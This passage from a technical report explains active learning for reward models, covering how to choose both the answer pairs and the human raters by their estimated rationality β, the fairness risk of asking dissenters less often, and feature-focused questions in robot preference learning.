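In these simulations, the system had every specialist's exact β for every question, which the researchers acknowledge isn't available with real people. They suggest estimating β from the variation in raters' answers to similar questions, or training a neural network to predict it.

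In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) sort language model prompts into topics such as law, mathematics and economics, and give each rater a separate β for each topic. Their system then chooses the next pair of chatbot answers and the rater together, whereas earlier studies chose only one or the other.

They use a criterion from the statistics of experiments, D-optimality, which shrinks the overall volume of uncertainty about the reward weights as fast as possible. For a single new answer, it amounts to choosing the pair and the rater with the highest

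score = β² × p × (1 − p) × variance of the learner's current estimate of the gap

The variance favours pairs the learner is unsure about. The rest of the formula is the precision from earlier, so the criterion doesn't always select the rater with the highest β.

Suppose a doctor has a β of 2 on medical questions and a musician has a β of 0.5 on them. If two medical answers have a gap of 1, the doctor's judgement scores about seven times as high as the musician's. If the gap is 6, the doctor is virtually certain to pick the better answer, and the musician's judgement scores far higher because their occasional mistakes would reveal the size of the gap. The learner doesn't know the true gap, so it has to use its current estimate. If that estimate is too large, it may choose the musician when the doctor's judgement would score higher.

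Some earlier methods for choosing pairs avoid this dependence by approximating the choice formula with a straight line, which removes p × (1 − p) from the score. If the same approximation were used to choose raters, it would always favour the rater with the highest β.

Liu, Shi and Sun prove that, as the number of answers T grows, their estimates reach the smallest possible volume of uncertainty and the loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Four times as many answers roughly halve the upper bound on the loss. In their simulations and tests on language-model data, choosing both which pairs to compare and which raters to ask worked better than the alternatives they tried.

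The theory assumes that the system knows every β and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, taken from a language model without its last layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, warns that criteria of this kind often rely on a local approximation to the reward model, whose quality researchers haven't fully studied. For choosing pairs alone, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a problem-specific guarantee on the number of answers a learner needs.

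### Who gets asked

Selecting raters by β can exclude people with unusual values. Liu, Shi and Sun estimate their coefficients for real raters from PRISM, a data set of chatbot ratings. Raj attributed most of the stable differences between raters in that data set to their values. If a low β̂ on such data partly reflects disagreement with the majority, a system that avoids raters with a low β̂ will ask dissenters less and less often. Its estimates will also look more certain, because the people it still asks tend to agree.

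Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that experts may charge more because they belong to privileged groups. They suggest setting fairness limits on how the system distributes questions and auditing the estimated coefficients.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) questions whether subjective tasks should aim for a single right answer, since the designer may want to know the range of opinion. It describes methods that choose raters to represent the population and its different perspectives. It also argues that a selection rule now has to decide whether a person or a language model should answer, and which one. In this report's terms, a language model would be another rater with its own β and price, though its mistakes may be systematic rather than random.

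### Telling the rater what to look at

People who compare two robot movements may overlook some features, just as they do when they demonstrate a task. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues therefore apply their feature-specific coefficients to comparisons and set new values for each question. The robot tells the person which feature to focus on. For example, if the person neglected the distance to a bystander in earlier demonstrations, the robot asks them to focus on that distance. When it interprets the answer, it uses a positive β for that feature and 0 for all the others.

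The robot chooses each question by information gain. With the prior described earlier, its uncertainty is mostly about the neglected features, so the most informative pairs usually differ on those features.

In simulation, Merker and colleagues tested 20 combinations of a task and one or two neglected features. With the new prior, the learned reward scored 13.0% higher than with standard question selection after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination.

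The prior alone produced these gains, with the same β for every feature. Adding the instructions and the feature-specific coefficients made little difference when two features were neglected. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers about the distance to a bystander can show that the person cares about it, but not how much it matters compared with keeping away from a laptop. The weight on the distance keeps growing, and the other weights shrink because the method limits the overall length of the weight vector.

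The instructions helped real people more than they helped simulated raters, probably because people have limited attention, whereas simulated raters weigh every feature perfectly without being told to. In the user study, twelve people answered ten questions per task, with and without the new prior and with and without instructions. The new prior and the instructions each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), by about the same amount when used alone. Together, they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

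The instructions also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Still, people didn't significantly prefer the versions with instructions. One participant liked balancing the features, and another wasn't sure how much to prioritize the one the robot had named.

Such reactions matter for the choice model as well as for comfort. If someone ignores the instruction and picks a movement because it stays away from the laptop, the robot will attribute the choice to the bystander. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction to more features as the robot resolves its uncertainty, but they haven't yet tested when to do this or whether the change would confuse people.
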